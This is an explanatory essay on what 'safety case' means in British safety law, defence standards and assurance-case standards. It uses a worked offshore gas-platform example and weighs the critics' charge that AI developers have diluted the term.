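# The term "safety case": its engineering meaning and its use in AI governance

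## What is a safety case, and what is the dispute about?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given operating environment. The system might be a nuclear reactor, a railway, a military aircraft or an oil platform. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and in several British industries a regulator must accept it before work may begin. Britain formally introduced the practice for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Since 2024, AI companies, government institutes and policy researchers have also written about safety cases for the most capable AI models, and some safety engineers think the term has lost much of its meaning as it has been applied to AI.

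### Claims, arguments and evidence

Every safety case has a main claim, a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence is material that a sceptic could inspect, such as test results, design drawings or accident records. The argument gives the reasons this evidence is enough to support the main claim, usually by breaking that claim into smaller ones until a piece of evidence can settle each.

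Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s, goals (the claims) branch downward through strategies (the reasoning) to solutions (references to data or results). Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a similar notation built from the three elements in its name. Neither notation is specific to safety. The more general term for an argument of this form about any property of a system, such as security or reliability, is "assurance case".

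A claim of safety also needs an operating context, meaning the stated use, users and surroundings for which it is meant to hold. A car that is safe on a road may be unsafe on rough ground with an off-centre load. The case may fail when the context changes, which is one reason engineers update a safety case from early design until the owner scraps the system.

Safety cases belong to goal-setting regulation, in which the regulator sets the result and the operator chooses how to get the risk low enough, then must argue that its methods work. Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator specifies what a company must build or do, such as a wall of a certain thickness or an inspection every six months, and checks that the company has done it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the move away from prescriptive rules to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s,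 after which critics complained that rulebooks gave companies little reason to think through the safety of a whole system. Rules also go out of date. But a safety case needs a competent reader, who may still approve a poor one, and Buhl and colleagues concede that outsiders find published rules easier to scrutinise.

### Hazard, risk and how much risk is too much

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as flammable gas under pressure. A hazardous event is an occurrence that can cause harm, such as a leak of that gas. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The duty holder is the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk, usually whoever creates it.

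No gas platform has zero risk, so a safety case needs a risk criterion (some sources say "risk threshold"), which is a level of risk that the system must not exceed. The criterion must be set before anyone judges the case, because an operator who could choose it afterwards could pick one that the system already meets. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that a safety case exists to show that a system meets a target, and that the target has to come from outside the safety case.

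British practice supplies actual numbers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, gives these boundaries:

| Who is at risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| A worker | 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year | 1 in a million a year |
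| A member of the public | 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year | 1 in a million a year |

HSE proposes a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the chance of a single accident at a major industrial site that could kill fifty people or more.

HSE calls these figures guidelines, to be interpreted with common sense, and says that the upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate in mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas, was 1 in 14,564. The limit for workers comes from an earlier HSE document on nuclear power stations, in which HSE warned that other industries might not have exactly the same limits.

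The duty holder must keep the risk under the limit and also reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five staff from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. HSE deliberately weights the test towards safety, so a cost somewhat larger than the benefit does not excuse the duty holder.

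### An example: gas on an offshore platform

Suppose gas runs at high pressure through one module of an offshore platform. The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for HSE's criteria and the figures from its guidance on costs.

The hazard is the gas, and the hazardous event is a leak that ignites and explodes. Say that a serious leak occurs once in ten years, that one leak in ten ignites, and that an explosion has a 1 in 10 chance of killing the most exposed worker. The yearly risk to that worker is

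1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

which uses up HSE's whole limit on one hazard. The same worker also travels by helicopter and can fall down a stairwell. Risktec, a risk consultancy, sets the 1 in 1,000 figure beside a list that includes transport accidents, slips and drowning as well as gas explosions. So the operator allots a twentieth of the limit to explosions in this module, and the criterion becomes 1 in 20,000 a year.

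The operator then adds two safeguards. Gas detectors trigger valves that shut off the flow before an explosive cloud can form, which works in nine leaks out of ten. A separate set of detectors cuts the power to equipment that might spark, which prevents nine out of ten of the ignitions that would otherwise follow. If the safeguards fail independently, the risk falls by a factor of 100, to 1 in 100,000 a year, which is a fifth of what the criterion allows.

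The main claim is that on this platform, with this crew and at this gas pressure, the most exposed worker's yearly risk of death from an explosion in the module is below 1 in 20,000. The case for it might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Serious leaks occur about once in ten years | Leak records from other platforms | Those platforms have similar pipework, pressure and maintenance |
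| Without safeguards, one leak in ten ignites, and one explosion in ten kills the most exposed worker | Ignition records, blast modelling, shift rosters | The model and the rosters match this module's layout and crew |
| The valves stop nine leaks in ten | 200 trial releases, 180 stopped | The trials covered the leak sizes and winds expected in the module |
| Cutting the power prevents nine ignitions in ten | 200 trial trips, 180 successful; survey of ignition sources | The survey found no significant source of ignition that stays live |
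| The two safeguards do not fail together | Wiring drawings, analysis of shared faults | They have separate detectors, wiring and power supplies |

The operator must still show that the risk is ALARP, because 1 in 100,000 falls in the tolerable region. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for onshore major-hazard sites and since withdrawn, gives the operator two questions to answer: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" Suppose that a £2 million blast wall would halve the remaining risk. If twenty workers each face an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 for twenty-five years, the expected number of deaths is 0.005, and the wall would prevent half of that, or 0.0025. At £1.65 million for each death avoided, the guidance's figure for 2008, the wall's benefit is a little over £4,000. Its cost is nearly 500 times its benefit, and the highest ratio that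 the guidance mentions as a possible cut-off is 10.

The decision to leave the wall out looks less easy if the operator also counts lost assets among the harms avoided, as the guidance allows. With both safeguards working as claimed, the chance of an explosion over the twenty-five years is about 1 in 400. If an explosion would destroy a platform worth £1 billion, halving that chance is worth £1.25 million, and the ratio drops below 2. The answer depends on what the operator chose to count, and a reviewer can dispute that choice only if the operator has written it down.

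Now suppose that the operator hands over only its test results, which accurately show that the valves and the power cut each worked in 180 of 200 tests. A reader could not tell how often leaks occur, what level of risk the operator was aiming at, or whether anyone tried the detectors in a wind that carries gas away from them. The most serious omission is whether the two safeguards fail independently, because the test results would be the same either way. If the same detectors trigger both safeguards, and faulty detectors cause most of the failures, the valves and the power cut will tend to fail in the same leaks. The combined failure rate is then closer to 1 in 10 than to 1 in 100, and the worker's risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year, twice the criterion.

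Engineers and AI writers agree that a safety case "is not just a collection of decision-relevant information", as Buhl and colleagues write. Feakins and colleagues say that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

### The dispute over AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers or users intend.

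Engineers complain that "safety case" now covers documents that lack the features that gave the term its meaning. Feakins and colleagues find that the AI literature focuses mostly on safety at release, based on tests of a finished model, whereas an engineer would expect the developer to identify and reduce hazards from the start of development. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, go further and charge that AI companies have "redefined" the method. AI writers see themselves as adapting a flexible tool. Buhl and colleagues find it appealing in large part because it prescribes no particular technique, so developers can use whatever suits a technology that changes quickly and whose future versions nobody yet knows how to make reliably safe. The two sides are probably closer than "redefined" implies, since Feakins and colleagues also want safety cases for frontier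 AI and sketch one themselves.

The charge of dilution can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

People may have dropped some of the requirements for a safety case while keeping the name. On the platform, an operator would be doing this if they left the last row out of the table or never stated a criterion. Anyone can check for this by comparing a document with the list of what a safety case must contain. The complaint about arguing only from tests at release is an example.

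People may instead have applied the term to a new kind of object while keeping as many of the requirements as they could. A platform has a location, a crew and a known purpose, whereas people use a general-purpose AI model for purposes its developer never listed. Buhl and colleagues accept that the operating context in a frontier AI case will often be wide release with open-ended use. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that nobody can assess safety in the abstract. They point out that aviation authorities approve a particular design against particular airworthiness requirements, and that no standard assessment exists for vehicles in general. The disagreement is about how far the method can be extended, so the objection could apply even to a developer who had worked carefully.

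Some people may use the term for its prestige. "Safety case" is associated with nuclear reactors and military aircraft, so a document with that title can gain prestige whatever it contains. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that people can use Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) for general reasoning, under the name "assurance case". They object to the term "safety case" in defence work, where it implies conformity with military standards that AI companies' frameworks do not meet, and where misused safety terms can mislead the duty holders who approve systems. Feakins and colleagues note that AI papers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in dangerous industries. They argue that this use is no reason to adopt the name if none of the techniques from those industries carry over. A developer could meet the objection about prestige by choosing a more modest title, without changing the analysis.

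## What does British law require of a safety case?

British law has no general definition of a safety case. Each dangerous industry has its own rules, which differ on who must write the document, what it must contain and whether a regulator can reject it. The rules for offshore oil and gas are unusually detailed and explicitly allow the regulator to reject a safety case.

### From nuclear licences to Piper Alpha

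Britain's first safety case regime was for nuclear power. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a company needs a site licence to run a reactor, and the regulator attaches safety conditions to the licence. One condition, quoted in *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case* (Conlin, Brabazon and Lee, 2003), requires the licensee to make "adequate arrangements for the production and assessment of safety cases", meaning documents that justify safety from design to decommissioning. This requirement is in the licence conditions rather than in the Act, which may be why Feakins and colleagues date the nuclear regime from 1965 and Conlin and colleagues date it from 1971.

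Under that condition, the licensee arranges the assessment of its own safety cases. The regulator keeps control through other licence conditions, under which it can require the licensee to get its consent before starting a given stage of construction or commissioning.

The offshore rules were a response to the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, when leaking gas condensate exploded on an oil and gas platform in the North Sea and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. The platform had a work permit system meant to prevent this, but the crew did not follow it properly, so the disaster was as much a failure of management as of equipment.

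According to HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2006), Cullen's central recommendation was to make whoever operates or owns an offshore installation write a safety case, which HSE would then have to accept. The government transferred responsibility for offshore safety to HSE in April 1991, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put the recommendation into law.

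Ministers have since replaced those regulations twice. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in March 2006, lists what changed with the 2005 version. Operators no longer had to submit a separate safety case for a platform's design, only an earlier "design notification" that HSE would comment on but not accept or reject. The 2005 version also dropped the specific requirements for quantified risk assessment and the requirement to demonstrate in the safety case that risks were as low as reasonably practicable. Operators instead had to demonstrate that they would comply with health and safety law on major accidents. HSE denied that this lowered the standard, because the duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable remained in primary legislation.

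After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the European Union passed a directive on offshore safety. Britain implemented it through the third version of its regulations, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which widened the definition of a major accident to include major environmental damage. These apply in the territorial sea and on the continental shelf beyond it. The 2005 Regulations now apply only in internal waters. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* gives river estuaries and sea lochs as examples. HSE reviewed the 2015 Regulations in 2020 and recommended keeping them.

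### What an offshore operator has to do

Suppose the operator of the gas platform described earlier wants to begin production. Under the 2015 Regulations, the operator is the duty holder, whereas for a rig that drills but does not produce, it is the owner. Contracting out the work does not remove the duty. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a note for inspectors on the previous regulations, tells them to challenge any duty holder that claims essential safety provisions are outside its control because another company runs the platform day to day.

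The operator first sends the regulator a design notification, early enough to act on any comments the regulator makes within three months. The notification describes the chosen design, the alternatives considered and the criteria for choosing between them. The operator must later state in the safety case how far it took the regulator's comments into account.

The safety case itself must contain enough detail to demonstrate four things:

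- The operator's management system is adequate to ensure compliance with the law and satisfactory management of contractors.
- The operator has adequate arrangements for auditing that system.
- The operator has identified all hazards that could cause a major accident.
- The operator has evaluated the risks of major accidents and has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them.

A major accident includes a fire or explosion with a significant potential to kill or seriously injure someone on the installation, so the leak in the example qualifies. It also includes other work-related events that kill or seriously injure five or more people.

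A schedule to the Regulations lists 24 kinds of information. The operator must give the largest number of people expected on board, a plan of the location, and the weather and seabed conditions the platform may face. It must state any limits on safe operation in the design specification, and distinguish the operations the platform could perform from those it will perform. Other entries cover the refuge where workers would shelter from fire or smoke, their routes to it, and how they would leave the platform. The operator must also summarise any part workers played in preparing the case.

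The operator must send the safety case to the regulator at least six months before it intends to start operating the platform, unless the regulator allows less time. For oil and gas, the regulator is HSE acting jointly with the Secretary of State. In practice, according to HSE's *Safety Cases*, HSE and the energy department's offshore petroleum regulator act together as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR). Specialists assess the parts of the case within their fields, and OMAR can demand more information or changes before it decides. The operator may not operate the platform until OMAR accepts the safety case.

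#### What acceptance means

Under the 2005 Regulations, HSE told its inspectors that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". They were to accept a case if it contained all the required information, showed no significant breach of the law without a plan to correct it, and had no deficient demonstrations. A demonstration was deficient if, for example, mistakes in identifying hazards had probably invalidated the operator's decisions about risk, or if further measures to reduce risk were reasonably practicable. An inspector who thought that the operator in the example should have built the blast wall would therefore have had grounds to refuse the case.

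HSE said that acceptance rests on the information in the safety case and any clarifications from the operator, and that "no verification is involved". An inspector reading the case might therefore not find out if the operator described two sets of gas detectors as separate when they were really the same set. For this reason, HSE treated an intentionally misleading case as a serious contravention.

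The law assigns the physical checking to a different person, the verifier. The operator must set up a scheme under which an independent and competent person examines and, where appropriate, tests the parts of the platform that matter most to preventing major accidents. These would include the gas detectors and shut-off valves in the example. The verifier may not examine anything they have been responsible for. But the operator selects the verifier, who reports failings to the operator and has no power under the scheme to stop production. A separate body can refuse permission, and both it and the verifier depend partly on what the operator tells them.

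#### After acceptance

Once OMAR has accepted the safety case, the operator must follow the procedures and arrangements in it that may affect safety or the environment. Departing from them is a criminal offence unless the operator can prove one of a few narrow defences, for instance that following a procedure would not have been in the interests of people's safety and that there was too little time to revise the case. The operator therefore has a reason to describe the platform as it will actually run, because it will be legally bound by any promise it makes to impress the regulator.

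The operator must revise the case when appropriate, and a material change takes effect only after the regulator accepts the revision. Moving the platform to a new location always counts as a material change. Even without changes, the operator must review the whole case thoroughly within five years of its first acceptance and at least every five years after that, and send the regulator a summary of each review. The operator may not dismantle the platform until the regulator has accepted a version of the case that covers the dismantling.

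The regulator can also order a revision on its own initiative, giving reasons, and suspend the safety case if it does not accept the operator's revision. The platform must then stop operating. Under a separate power, the regulator can prohibit operation if it considers the proposed measures against major accidents insufficient. The operator can appeal to the Secretary of State, but the regulator's decision stands during the appeal.

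After trial on indictment, the maximum penalty for breaking the Regulations is two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. For less serious cases in the lower courts, the maximum prison term is three months in England and Wales and twelve months in Scotland. Under the 2005 Regulations, HSE told inspectors to treat an improvement notice as the starting point if someone ran an installation without an accepted case, and also to consider prosecution. An incomplete or late submission was not in itself an offence, since the operator could not start work.

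### Does the law ask for an argument?

The 2015 Regulations define a safety case as "a document containing the particulars specified" in the relevant schedule and in regulation 16, which lists what a safety case must demonstrate. The word "argument" does not appear in that definition, in regulation 16 or in the schedules that set out the contents of a safety case. The schedule for a production platform does not use "demonstrate" either. Most of its entries require a description, a plan or "particulars".

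Any requirement that a safety case contain an argument must therefore come from the word "demonstrate" in regulation 16. HSE read the same word in the 2005 Regulations as "show" rather than "prove", and told inspectors that prima facie information, which is convincing unless something contradicts it, should be enough. This standard is fairly undemanding, but HSE also said that an acceptable document contains "a reasoned case for health and safety", which a collection of facts alone would not provide.

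The word "argument" appears in HSE's assessment principles, under which a safety case should present "the main arguments clearly and succinctly", with enough supporting detail to make them convincing. An operator may refer to other documents for additional support, but the essential parts of the case must be in the safety case itself. Under the fourth principle, the operator should use a systematic process to identify all reasonably foreseeable major accident hazards and the events that might trigger them. OMAR still assesses safety cases against principles published under the same title, so an operator who supplied every item in the schedule but did not explain why the platform was safe would probably not get permission to start.

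Conlin and colleagues thought the gap between demonstration and argument had done real damage. Two of them worked for an engineering consultancy, and their paper developed expert advice to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. They pointed out that the dictionary meaning of "demonstration" is scientific proof, which nobody can supply for an organisation's safety. They concluded that the word must mean a reasoned explanation in the regulations, and proposed calling this an argument.

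Their proposal used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, in which a sound argument needs four parts. For the platform, the claim might be that the shut-off valves stop nine leaks in ten, and the grounds would be the 200 trial releases. The warrant explains why the grounds support the claim, which here is that the trials covered the leak sizes and winds expected in the module. The backing is the wider experience that gives reason to trust such trials. A strong argument also states how confident the reader should be and what circumstances would defeat it, such as a fault that disables the detectors and valves together.

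Many of the documents they criticised fell well short of this. Operators described their management systems without showing that those systems suited the hazards. Risk assessments began after the important choices had been made, so an oil refiner might analyse the dangers of hydrofluoric acid without explaining why it had rejected processes that avoid the acid. The authors partly blamed the regulations, which required a demonstration only for certain sections and a description for the rest. Their evidence is a professional judgement from 2003, not a count of safety cases, but similar wording remains in the 2015 schedule.

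### The same document under other names

The nearest onshore equivalent is the safety report. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) apply to sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, such as refineries and chemical works, and require operators of the most hazardous sites to write one. Its contents are much like those of an offshore safety case, and include the identification of major accident hazards and a demonstration that the operator has taken the necessary measures. The regulator examines the report, sends the operator its conclusions, and must prohibit operation if the measures are seriously deficient. Unlike with an offshore safety case, the regulator does not formally accept the report.

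Conlin and colleagues suspected that the word "report" weakened the documents that operators wrote under the earlier COMAH regulations of 1999, because it invites description. But the official guidance at the time defined "demonstration" to include making "the case/argument through the information given". HSE also seems to attach little importance to the difference in name, since its *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions* (2025) gives inspectors one approach for assessing "safety cases/reports (or other formal documents)".

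Railway law no longer requires a document called a "safety case", but regulators can still refuse companies permission to operate. Under 1994 regulations, Railtrack, which owned the tracks, had to accept the safety cases of the train companies that ran on them, and HSE accepted Railtrack's own. New regulations in 2000, the year after the Ladbroke Grove crash killed 31 people, made HSE responsible for accepting the train companies' cases as well. In 2006 the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations replaced railway safety cases with safety certificates for train operators and safety authorisations for those who manage the tracks. A company applies by showing how its safety management system meets the requirements, and a train operator may not run trains without a certificate.

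The choice of term probably depends more on each law's origin than on any theory of what a safety case is. COMAH implements a European directive that uses "safety report", and the railway regulations of 2006 implemented one that uses "safety certificate" and "safety authorisation". The offshore regulations are a partial exception, because Britain had used "safety case" offshore for over twenty years and kept it even though the 2013 directive behind the regulations uses "report on major hazards".

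Parliament adopted the term for high-rise housing in the Building Safety Act 2022, passed after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The Act requires a "safety case report" for occupied residential buildings in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The organisation or person with the main responsibility for the building must assess the risks of fire spreading and of structural failure, take all reasonable steps to control them, and describe both in the report. In the official guidance, the safety case is all the information about those risks, and the report summarises it. For offshore installations, by contrast, the safety case must be a self-contained document.

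The building regulator examines the report when it decides whether to issue a certificate for the building, after people have already moved in. It can then refuse the certificate and enforce the underlying duties. An offshore crew, by contrast, cannot start work until a regulator has accepted the safety case. Only some regimes therefore require regulatory acceptance before work begins, and a statute can use the term "safety case" without requiring it.

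### Which features come from law?

Seven features are useful for comparing one use of the term with another. Offshore law provides a clear basis for most of them:

| Feature | Basis in the offshore regime |
|---|---|
| Defined system and operating context | Required by the Regulations, including the location, conditions, planned operations and safe limits |
| Systematic hazard identification | The Regulations require the operator to identify all major accident hazards; the systematic process comes from HSE's principles |
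| Risk criterion set outside the case | Legislation contains the duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable; the numerical limits come from HSE guidance |
| Explicit argument from evidence to claim | The Regulations say "demonstrate"; the requirement for arguments comes from HSE's principles |
| Upkeep through the system's life | Required by the Regulations, from operation to dismantling |
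| Named duty holder | Required by the Regulations |
| Independent review with power to refuse | Required by the Regulations |

The weakest entries are the argument and the risk criterion. The argument, which is the core of the engineering definition, depends on how HSE interprets one verb. British law places the risk criterion outside the safety case, since an operator cannot rewrite the duty to reduce risk, but it leaves the regulator and the operator to judge what is reasonably practicable on a particular platform.

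The engineers' one-sentence definition has the opposite gaps. It includes a system, a context and an argument, but no duty holder or regulator, and it doesn't require anyone to keep the document up to date or follow it. A company outside these regimes can therefore write a safety case that meets the definition, put its system into use before anyone else has read the document, and later depart from it without breaking safety case law.

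## How do defence and international standards define the terms?

The definition of a safety case that Feakins and colleagues quote comes from Defence Standard 00-56 (Def Stan 00-56), which sets out the safety work that the UK Ministry of Defence expects from its suppliers of military equipment. A supplier has to follow the standard only if the Ministry includes it in the contract.

Issue 4 of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and requires it to provide a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The current edition, Issue 8 (2023), keeps this wording almost unchanged.

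### The definition phrase by phrase

The first phrase, "structured argument", makes explicit a requirement that the offshore regulations only imply with the verb "demonstrate". Under Issue 4, the argument must show that the evidence in the safety case is sufficient, so test results alone do not meet the requirement. The argument must also suit the system, so dangerous, complicated or unfamiliar systems need more thorough arguments. The clauses on safety cases do not specify a notation, so the supplier can use GSN, CAE or ordinary prose.

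The "body of evidence" comes from what Issue 8 calls the information set, which is all the design and analysis data that bear on safety. The supplier must keep enough of this data for someone else to review and repeat the analysis. The evidence should be objective where practicable and must be diverse, so that a mistake in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. On the gas platform described earlier, the 200 trial releases would be more convincing alongside records of how the same valves performed during real leaks elsewhere, because a flaw in the trials would not affect those records.

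Issue 8 also requires engineering work capable of finding "counter-evidence", meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim. If the supplier finds any, a reader must be able to trace it from the safety case report, which summarises the case.

The Ministry does not define "compelling", "comprehensible" or "valid" in either issue. "Compelling" presumably means that the evidence is strong enough to persuade a competent reader. The conference paper *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, on evidence-based safety standards, describes how much evidence is enough as one of the subtlest questions in constructing a safety argument. "Valid" seems to mean more than logically sound, since Issue 4 of the standard tells suppliers to update the safety case after remedial action "to ensure that it is valid". A case can apparently become invalid because the system has changed, even if the original reasoning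 was sound. On comprehensibility, Issue 8 recommends a single safety case where possible, but warns that it may grow too large to understand.

Only a reader can apply the standard of quality these adjectives set, so the definition presupposes a critical reader. It does not identify that reader or give them any power.

The last two phrases limit the supplier's claim to a stated use and operating environment. Under Issue 4, the supplier must agree the system's boundaries and operating environment with the Ministry. Issue 8 requires the supplier to define the system's application, its environment and any other systems it will interact with.

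Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a limit of this kind usually depends on a person to enforce it, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. A driverless car has no such person, so it must itself avoid conditions outside its limits and respond safely if it meets them unexpectedly. Koopman and Widen therefore want the definition of safety to include enforcement of the limits, because a supplier who only writes them down has dealt with just part of the problem.

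### How the Ministry changed the supplier's duties

The standard began as an interim document in April 1991, and the Ministry's Issue 2 followed in December 1996. The approach changed most with Issue 3, released in January 2005. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) explains that the Ministry moved away from mandating specific processes and instead required suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments in a safety case. This particularly helped suppliers who used off-the-shelf components, since they could hardly apply a mandatory process to something another company had already built. Hamilton expected the change to be difficult because both suppliers and buyers would need new skills.

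Issue 4 clarified the text and removed the "interim" label. Since then, the Ministry has changed the contract terms around the definition more than the definition itself.

The standard's revision note for Issue 8 describes the main change as replacing "should" with "shall" throughout, to avoid "commercial ambiguity". A supplier can treat "should" as a recommendation, but "shall" is a requirement. Issue 4 had already used "shall" for the duty to produce a safety case, so Issue 8 probably restored some obligations that intermediate editions had softened. The Ministry and the supplier may still agree to remove or replace a clause, but a supplier that proposes this must show that the change would not harm safety or weaken the evidence for it.

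Older editions also remain in use. Ministry of Defence guidance expects new projects to use the current issue but lets projects with older contracts keep the issue they started with. Suppliers may therefore have written the safety cases for equipment in service today under different rules.

The two issues also differ on who decides whether a risk is acceptable. In Issue 4, the duty holder was a person in the Ministry with specific responsibilities for managing the system's safety, and the supplier wrote the safety case on that person's behalf. The two had to agree that the evidence was sufficient before they accepted a risk, and if they could not agree, they negotiated with an independent arbitrator. Under Issue 8, only an "accountable person", someone empowered to make executive decisions about safety, can judge whether a risk is tolerable and ALARP. The supplier's safety case supports that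 decision. An offshore operator, by contrast, is the duty holder and writes its own safety case.

Issue 8 expands the list of hazards for suppliers to consider, explicitly including cyberattacks, harm from a system that is working normally, and unfamiliar ways in which new technology might fail. It also has notes on machine learning. A supplier normally has to trace each safety requirement to the part of the design that meets it, which may be impossible if the software learned its behaviour from data. In that case, the Ministry expects the supplier to provide a different argument that the system meets the requirement.

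The definition of "safe", on the other hand, has become much shorter. In Issue 4, a system was safe in a given application and environment if someone had demonstrated that its risks were ALARP and either tolerable or broadly acceptable, and that it met the relevant prescriptive rules. In Issue 8, safe means "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm". The new definition omits the demonstration, the ALARP test and the context, but all three remain elsewhere in Issue 8.

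#### The case, the report and the aircraft

Under Issue 8, the supplier sends safety case reports, which summarise the safety case at a particular time, and a shorter "command summary" for whoever is in charge of the system in service. The supplier might not have to deliver the full case, so a Ministry official may read only a summary of it. A reader should in principle be able to trace the complete case from the report. The offshore regulator, by contrast, receives the safety case itself.

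According to Ministry of Defence guidance on Issue 4, a safety case is the basis for managing safety as well as a way to demonstrate it, and work on it should start at the concept stage of a project. A supplier that first assembled its argument just before delivery would therefore be late, even if the argument were convincing. Issue 8 adds to its definition that a safety case is "through-life" and covers procedures and people as well as physical components.

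Military aviation uses the term more strictly than the rest of defence and recognises only one kind of safety case, the "air system safety case". A supplier who would have to produce a safety case under the general standard produces a "safety assessment" instead. The Ministry seems to have thought that calling every supporting document a safety case would cause confusion.

### Assurance cases under ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026

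"Assurance case" has its own international standard for systems and software, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, published by the standards organisations ISO and IEC and the engineering institute IEEE. Part 1, *Systems and software engineering*, covers vocabulary and concepts, and Part 2 covers the structure of an assurance case.

Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011) gives the clearest short description of an assurance case, though ISO and IEC have since replaced that edition. An assurance case includes a top-level claim about a property of a system or product, a systematic argument for that claim, and the evidence and explicit assumptions behind the argument. The 2011 edition also had a clause on justifying the argument's method of reasoning, and Part 1 covers the same subject.

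The gas platform can illustrate each part:

| Part | On the platform |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The most exposed worker's yearly risk of death from an explosion in the module is below 1 in 20,000 |
| Argument | Leaks are rare, few would ignite, and two safeguards reduce the risk further |
| Evidence | Leak records, trial releases, wiring drawings |
| Assumption | Maintenance will continue at its present standard |
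| Justification | Multiplying the failure rates is legitimate because the safeguards fail independently |

The justification is easy to overlook because it concerns the reasoning rather than the platform directly. If the two safeguards share detectors, the justification fails even though the evidence is accurate.

The current edition of Part 2, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *IEEE 15026-2-2022* (2022), sets minimum requirements for the structure of an assurance case and the meaning of that structure. It now lists context, evidence, claims, inferences and arguments as separate components, along with a narrative introduction. It treats assumptions as part of the context and requires no particular notation.

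It also sets no requirements for the quality of the contents. Its purpose is to make the use of the terms consistent, so it specifies the structure of an assurance case but not the subject. The claim could be that a hospital's database keeps records confidential, or that a payroll program calculates tax correctly. If the platform's operator changed the claim from a risk below 1 in 20,000 to a risk below 1 in 10, the document would have the same structure and still be an assurance case. A reviewer would need another source, such as HSE's limits for workers, to show that 1 in 10 was unacceptable.

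This openness is reasonable in a standard meant for any property of any system. But a developer who cites ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 has shown only that readers can find the claim, the argument and the evidence, and readers still have to judge all three.

### Who decides what counts as safe?

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to address safety in standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Whether a risk is tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values. The guide sets no numerical limit on risk, but under its definition a manufacturer cannot decide alone what is tolerable.

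ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic failures, defines safety similarly. As Koopman and Widen explain, it defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable under society's moral concepts. The standard also has its own definition of a safety case, in which the claim is that the vehicle has "functional safety". This term concerns harm from malfunctions, so a car might have a good safety case of this kind and still injure someone while working as designed, for example because its sensors' range is too short. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with that problem.

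UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, adopts the safety case definition from Def Stan 00-56 but defines "safe" very differently. A vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", and "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in the safety case. These definitions are circular, so a reader can only learn what "safe" means by looking at what the safety case's author chose. Koopman and Widen say this gives authors latitude and makes them responsible for defining "safe".

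That choice matters because developers may prefer a convenient criterion. According to Koopman and Widen, the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise mainly promoted the criterion that their cars should be safer overall than human drivers. Critics can dispute which human drivers are the right comparison, and a good average can hide a serious problem in particular situations. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. Nobody definitively showed that any of these harmed a person, but delaying fire engines puts people at risk even if the cars never crash.

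UL 4600 is stricter than ISO 26262 in other respects. It counts damage to property and the environment as losses, as well as injuries to people, and strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. The car industry more often checks each hazard on its own, which can miss a large total risk. If a car had 100 hazards that each caused one death per 100 million hours of driving, each might look acceptable, but together they would cause one death per million hours.

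British practice, Guide 51 and ISO 26262 therefore give good support to Khlaaf and Myers West's requirement that the target come from outside the safety case, but not every engineering standard does. UL 4600 lets a safety case's author set the risk criterion, and a critic who accuses an AI developer of abandoning engineering practice by doing the same has to account for this. The best reply is probably that UL 4600 also has extensive lists of matters the author must consider, which an AI developer may not have.

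### The seven features compared

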